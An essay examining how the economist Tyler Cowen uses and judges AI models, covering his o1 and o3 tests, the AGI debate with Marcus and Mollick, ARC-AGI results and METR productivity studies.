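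Cowen's remark may be fair for the questions he asks, many of which are about well-documented subjects he already knows, but it is poor advice for anyone who needs an exact quotation or reference. Bacon's book and the Lasker biography could settle those disputes, whereas asking the model again might only have produced more invented sources.

### Writing without AI

Cowen does not use AI to write his columns. On EconTalk in February 2026 he called writing "a great path to thinking" and said that ideas don't come to him in the shower. "I need to write to think or I need to talk to people," he told Roberts.

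He also writes for AI systems, which he called his best readers because they are patient and always understand the background. He wants them to learn how he thinks so people can consult a model of him in the future. Having an AI write his columns would defeat that purpose. He writes somewhat less than he used to and does more podcasts and personal appearances, where he faces less competition from AI.

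Cowen requires his students to use AI for a large part of their writing, and he grades what they and the AI produce together. He also wants them to learn to write without AI, mainly as a way of learning to think. To discourage cheating, he would have colleges test students in a locked room on 2–3% of their work and call in anyone whose results there were dramatically worse. That February he also told his class to learn Ricardo's model from an AI, then lectured on it himself and asked them to compare the two, though they did not have to tell him which was better.

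Fewer economists now write everything themselves. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran economics papers through a commercial AI detector. It classed almost nothing from 2022 as AI writing. In more recent papers, it flagged at least one 300-word stretch in roughly a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers and almost half of the economics papers on an open preprint server. The near absence of flagged text in 2022 suggests that false positives explain little of the rise.

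Cowen announced on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that his 2026 generative book, *The Marginal Revolution*, has about 40,000 words and "not a word from the AIs". The book is free online with Claude attached, and in it Cowen invites readers to have the AI make an index, argue against a claim, or contrast his thinking with another public intellectual's.

The book is about marginalism, which transformed economics in the 1870s with the idea that people decide by weighing a little more of something against a little less. Cowen expects AI to make marginalism less important in research. Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research* disagrees, arguing that theory means more than formal models and that AI should make good economic reasoning more valuable. The blog New Savanna (2026) complains that Cowen ignores the debate over whether larger language models will be enough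 to reach AGI.

### The end of the research paper

In March, Cowen (2026) argued in *When will "the research paper" disappear in economics?* that the fixed paper was becoming obsolete. Researchers might submit data and code to a journal, and readers would ask an AI for whatever paper they wanted. Cowen would give the AI his name and ask what in the data was likely to interest him. Individual papers would no longer be scarce, so universities might give tenure to people who built tools, or "boxes", that others could use to produce research. He also suggested a Nobel Prize in economics for Anthropic and OpenAI.

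He made the idea more concrete in May, in a post quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026). One button at the end of a macroeconomics paper would update it with the latest data. Another would rerun the results under five other plausible specifications, meaning different choices of variables and methods. Eventually an AI "meta-paper" might answer any question about the subject.

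The second button would be useful, because a result that disappears under four of the five alternatives is probably fragile. But a reader could also keep pressing it until he got a version he liked. Searching for a preferred result this way is an old problem in economics, and the button would make it much easier.

Some of this is already possible. Cowen (2026), in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, excerpted a paper by Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro, who had a language model work through the published data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not overturn a result. It made a calculation at least ten times faster in 496 articles and developed a new extension in 923. Cowen commented that at some point, "in some cases", the paper would fade into the background,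 a milder claim than his March headline.

Schwartz and his colleagues could compare the model's results with the articles because these had been published in a fixed form. Bustillos could check Cowen's quotations because Bacon's text was also fixed. Papers that keep changing would need a record of every version, like the records programmers keep for their code, so that readers could see the version someone cited.

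## How Cowen judges what the models can do

Cowen tests a model by asking it many questions he wants answered and comparing its replies with what he would hear from the best people he could ask. In his Marginal Revolution post on o1 pro, he credited this comparison to the physicist Adam Brown. Brown had said on a podcast that the best way to get an answer was to call one of a handful of world experts, and the second best was to ask the leading AI models. Few people can call a world expert about Byzantine inflation, so asking the models is the best option most people have.

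Cowen gives benchmarks little weight, and he was not the only heavy user to do so. *o1 Turns Pro*, a review from December 2024, described evaluations as "negative selection" because they can rule a model out, but people have to try it to learn whether it is any good. AI companies can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, but they could hardly have prepared them for questions about whatever Cowen was reading that week.

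### The challenge to stump o1

In December 2024 Cowen told his readers that o1 was a very good economist and invited them to stump it. Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, tried at Econlib. He asked what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The right answer is that it depends on why the price rose, which Sumner didn't specify. The quantity goes up if buyers want more oil and down if producers are supplying less. Sumner calls the mistake of not asking why the price changed "reasoning from a price change".

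Sumner couldn't find o1, so he used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Even after repeated hints, its final answer was that consumption fell and production rose, which cannot both happen if the market stays in equilibrium. Several commenters then reported that o1 got the question right, and Sumner added an update to say so. One commenter had got the wrong answer from o1-mini in a couple of seconds and the correct one from o1 in 16 seconds.

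Two months later, in the o1 pro post, Cowen wrote that readers should discount "rather severely" what people unfamiliar with o1 pro say about AI's shortcomings. Sumner's oil question illustrates why. But people who found the cheaper models useless were the least likely to pay $200 for a better one, so anyone who followed this advice would hear mainly from satisfied users. Newer releases also don't reduce every fault; on OpenAI's own test, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1.

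Sumner also had a complaint about o1 itself. Cowen had asked it for an essay on why macroeconomists find inflation so hard to predict, and why that made them reject monetarism, which explains inflation mainly by the money supply. Sumner thought the essay was mostly empty clichés. It blamed changes in union strength and consumer behaviour, which he said had not made inflation any harder to predict, and it left out the interest that the Federal Reserve now pays on bank reserves. It also listed changes in the velocity of money alongside shadow banking and global financial flows. Velocity is defined as

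V = PY/M,

where PY is total spending on output and M is the money supply. A change in velocity is therefore the same thing as a change in the relationship between money and spending, which the essay was supposed to explain. Shadow banking and financial flows are possible reasons for it.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics* (2024). He said Sumner was grading the essay on whether inflation had become harder to predict, when it was mainly about why inflation is hard to explain today. He thought o1 was closer than Sumner to the research consensus on bank reserves and beat both Sumner and Paul Krugman on these issues. He didn't answer the point about velocity, which seems to be a fair one.

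Cowen and Sumner, two economists who know the subject, judged the same o1 essay by different standards. One ranked it modestly below the New York Times, and the other ranked it above two well-known members of their profession. Cowen praised o1 "as a reflection of what the profession believes", but Sumner thinks the profession is wrong. The prompt was also flawed because, as the commenter Vaidas Urba noticed, it asked for an editorial with a predetermined conclusion. Urba instead asked o1 for five arguments on each side and a verdict, and Sumner said the result was better than what many economics students would produce.

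Cowen claimed in the o1 pro post that the model would beat him and all his readers in an economics test. This is plausible for an exam with agreed answers, but it is less clear what winning would mean on a question like the one about inflation, where the examiners disagree.

### o3 and the price of a Burliuk

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. "I think it is AGI, seriously," Cowen wrote that day in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah" and suggested that AGI might be something he knows when he sees it.

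In a follow-up on Marginal Revolution, *A note on o3 and AGI*, Cowen gave three example questions. They were why the prose of the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño is so electrifying, why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Cowen said that even human experts could not answer these as well as o3, and that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" across a vast array of topics.

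The question about Burliuk is a better test than the ones about Bolaño's prose and Knoxville's future. Cowen collects art, and he mentioned that he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market, so he had some idea of what a very good answer would contain. Critics could argue about Bolaño's prose without settling the question, and nobody could check a forecast about Knoxville in April 2025.

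Burliuk was a leader of the Russian Futurists before the revolution and moved to the United States in 1922, where he painted for more than forty years. His early pictures are scarce and museums want work from that movement, while his American pictures are plentiful. A good answer would explain this, and might add that forgeries are common in Russian avant-garde art, so buyers pay more for an early picture with a documented history. Someone who knows the market can check whether the model has the right years, whether the sales it cites took place, and whether it has missed something dealers care about, but a reader who has never heard of Burliuk can judge only whether the explanation sounds sensible.

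The same explanation would sound sensible for plenty of other painters. Giorgio de Chirico's early work is also scarcer and more admired than most of his later work, so a model could give a decent answer with little information about Burliuk. Mondrian's early landscapes are far cheaper than his later abstract grids, so a good follow-up would be to ask why his early paintings cost more than his late ones. A model that explained the supposed difference instead of correcting the question would show that it was giving a stock explanation.

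One excellent answer about Burliuk is weak evidence of how well o3 would answer the next question. Suppose one model answers 80% of such questions well and another answers 50% well. A single good answer is only 1.6 times as likely to come from the better model, while ten in a row are about 110 times as likely, provided that Cowen chose the questions beforehand and didn't leave out any failures. He has asked so many questions that his general impression deserves more weight than three examples, but his readers have only the examples.

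He also knew that o3 had written the answer, and he was comparing it with his memory of a conversation. He could easily run a better test by asking the dealer and the model for 300 words each, having a friend remove the names, and then deciding which he preferred.

### Is it AGI?

Marcus attacked the AGI claim the next day. He complained that Cowen had ignored existing definitions, including those of the people who coined the term. The classic idea is roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. Marcus also complained that Cowen had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. He cited a test by Colin Fraser, another sceptic, in which o3 added fairly large whole numbers correctly only about 87% of the time, and fabrications documented by Transluce, a company that studies how models reason.

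In a follow-up post, Cowen conceded some of this. He didn't mind if people preferred not to call o3 AGI, and he accepted that it made mistakes and that questions simple for humans could trick it. That July, according to a summary of his interview on the technology show TBPN, he said AGI originally meant a system that passes the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, and matches human experts on intellectual tasks. By that definition, he thought AGI had arrived. This answers Marcus, though they could still argue about which intellectual tasks count.

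ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, is a hard case for Cowen's definition. Ordinary people get about 60% of the puzzles right. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind them, reported on 22 April that o3 had scored about 3% on its medium setting. Cowen had already admitted that simple questions might trick the model, but these puzzles are more than trick questions, because they are meant to test whether a model can cope with problems unlike those it has seen. Cowen's own examples hardly tested that ability, since people have written a great deal about Bolaño and trade policy, and at least something about Burliuk.

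Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a middle view in *On Jagged AGI*, which he wrote partly in response to Cowen. He said he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but that they could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By this he meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be relied on. Marcus said this was what he had always meant by calling language models "pointillistic".

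Cowen, Marcus and Mollick therefore agreed that o3 did very well on some problems and badly on others. Cowen cared more about the successes, which makes sense for someone who asks about Burliuk and can judge the reply. A company that wants a model to do its bookkeeping unchecked should care more about the 13% of additions that went wrong.

Bill Benzon raised a different doubt in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025). He was willing to believe that o3's performance was spectacular, even after applying a "fanboy discount" to Cowen's praise, but he asked about the physical world. Cowen said in the July interview that robotics was still far off, and he treated this as a reason AI would change the economy slowly. Benzon, however, suspects that a machine will not think profound thoughts until it is comfortable in the physical world.

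### What the later tests found

The 3% score soon stopped being a good guide to what AI could do. ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 72% on ARC-AGI-2 by June 2026. By then, ARC Prize had also released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch.

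That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way. It still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier.

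Marcus was impressed too. In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance". He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra was building them. But when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that month that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He had made much the same complaint about Cowen 17 months earlier. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange and accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI, since he had helped to write a definition and then turned to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

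Astra's results support Cowen's view that a low score on one benchmark is a poor reason to dismiss the technology, though they can't show that o3 was AGI in April 2025. However, the benchmarks measured how much the models improved, which Cowen's economics questions had largely stopped doing once o1 could answer them.

### Whether users can trust their impressions

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that a group of experienced programmers had misjudged how much AI was helping them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers afterwards estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they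 could use it.

Cowen wanted to discard the study. According to the summary of his TBPN interview, he objected that it had only 16 data points and that the one participant with prior AI experience had become more productive. He is right that 16 people is a small sample, and METR's range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The other objection is inaccurate, at least as the summary puts it. Becker and colleagues report that 93% of the programmers had used language models before and 44% had used Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial. Cowen was probably thinking of the one programmer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours. That person was 38% faster with AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*

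Later evidence is more favorable to Cowen. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 programmers, starting in August 2025. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for programmers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI.

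Cowen's choice of questions may make the models look more capable than they are. A person who uses a model all day learns what it is good at and stops asking it for other things, so his impression of it can improve even if the model doesn't. Cowen also mostly asks for things that fit in a written answer. He might think less of the models if he needed them for practical tasks, such as running a conference or rewiring a lamp.

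The programmers in the trial were wrong about time, so the result bears more directly on Cowen's statement in the same interview that AI had halved his podcast preparation. It does not show that he misjudges answers. Hours saved can also overstate the benefit. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. People use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth the trouble. Cowen would never have spent a day in a library finding out about the cuisine of northern Ghana, so getting a good answer in one minute did not save him a day.

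Cowen's judgments are more reliable when he grades the models on economics. In his Econlib post, Sumner warned about Gell-Mann amnesia, the novelist Michael Crichton's name for finding a newspaper full of errors on a subject you know and then trusting it on everything else. Sumner was disappointed by AI in monetary economics, his own field, and highly impressed by it elsewhere. Cowen is impressed in his own field as well, which is better evidence than praise from someone who can't spot the mistakes. His verdicts on Buddhism or Ghanaian food are weaker evidence, because he knows more about them than most people do but could still miss an error that a specialist would catch.

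### Why he expects slow change

Cowen believes that AGI has arrived, but he wrote in the original o3 post that it is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. He also didn't expect the release to move securities prices much, since investors already knew that AI was progressing rapidly.

His reason is that people and institutions are slow to change even when they know how to improve. In the July 2025 interview he gave the example of workplace culture, where many organisations still haven't adopted practices that economists have recommended for decades. He told Joel Hellermark, the founder of the AI company Sana, that AI might raise American growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%. After twenty years, that would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been.

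Cowen doesn't expect the technology itself to develop slowly. In his February 2026 column on AI's part in programming Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, he reported claims by Anthropic insiders that Claude wrote effectively all of the code behind the company's products. He added that how much humans had guided it was debatable. He had to rely on the companies, one of which he advises, because he could not have learned this by asking the models about economics.

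Cowen explained on EconTalk later that month that he prefers Claude or GPT to most current leaders because they give better answers about governance on average, although their views are not exactly his. Roberts doubted that AI would be good at this, because governing means making trade-offs and there is no single best solution to calculate. A good answer is also only part of the job, since a president has to get the policy through Congress. Cowen said the real problem was whether humans would listen. He expects AI to make some parts of government worse in the short run, as agencies are overwhelmed by high-quality but pointless comments on their proposed rules.

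By July 2026 Cowen thought events were proving him right. In TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026), he said people kept telling him they would have expected a model like Claude Fable 5 to make the world totally different, and it hadn't. He compared AI with the advances of 1995 to 1998, which he said had added half a percentage point to growth and seemed to him less impressive than AI.

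An unchanged world is weaker confirmation than he suggests, because one would also expect it if the models were less capable than he thinks. A better test would look at organizations where few people can slow the adoption of the models. Cowen expects young "AI maniacs", his name for people who master the technology in their spare time, to start companies with very few employees and high revenue, in fields from medicine to banking. These companies have no old habits, so if he is right about both the models and the institutions, they should pull ahead of older companies long before there is much effect on national growth figures.
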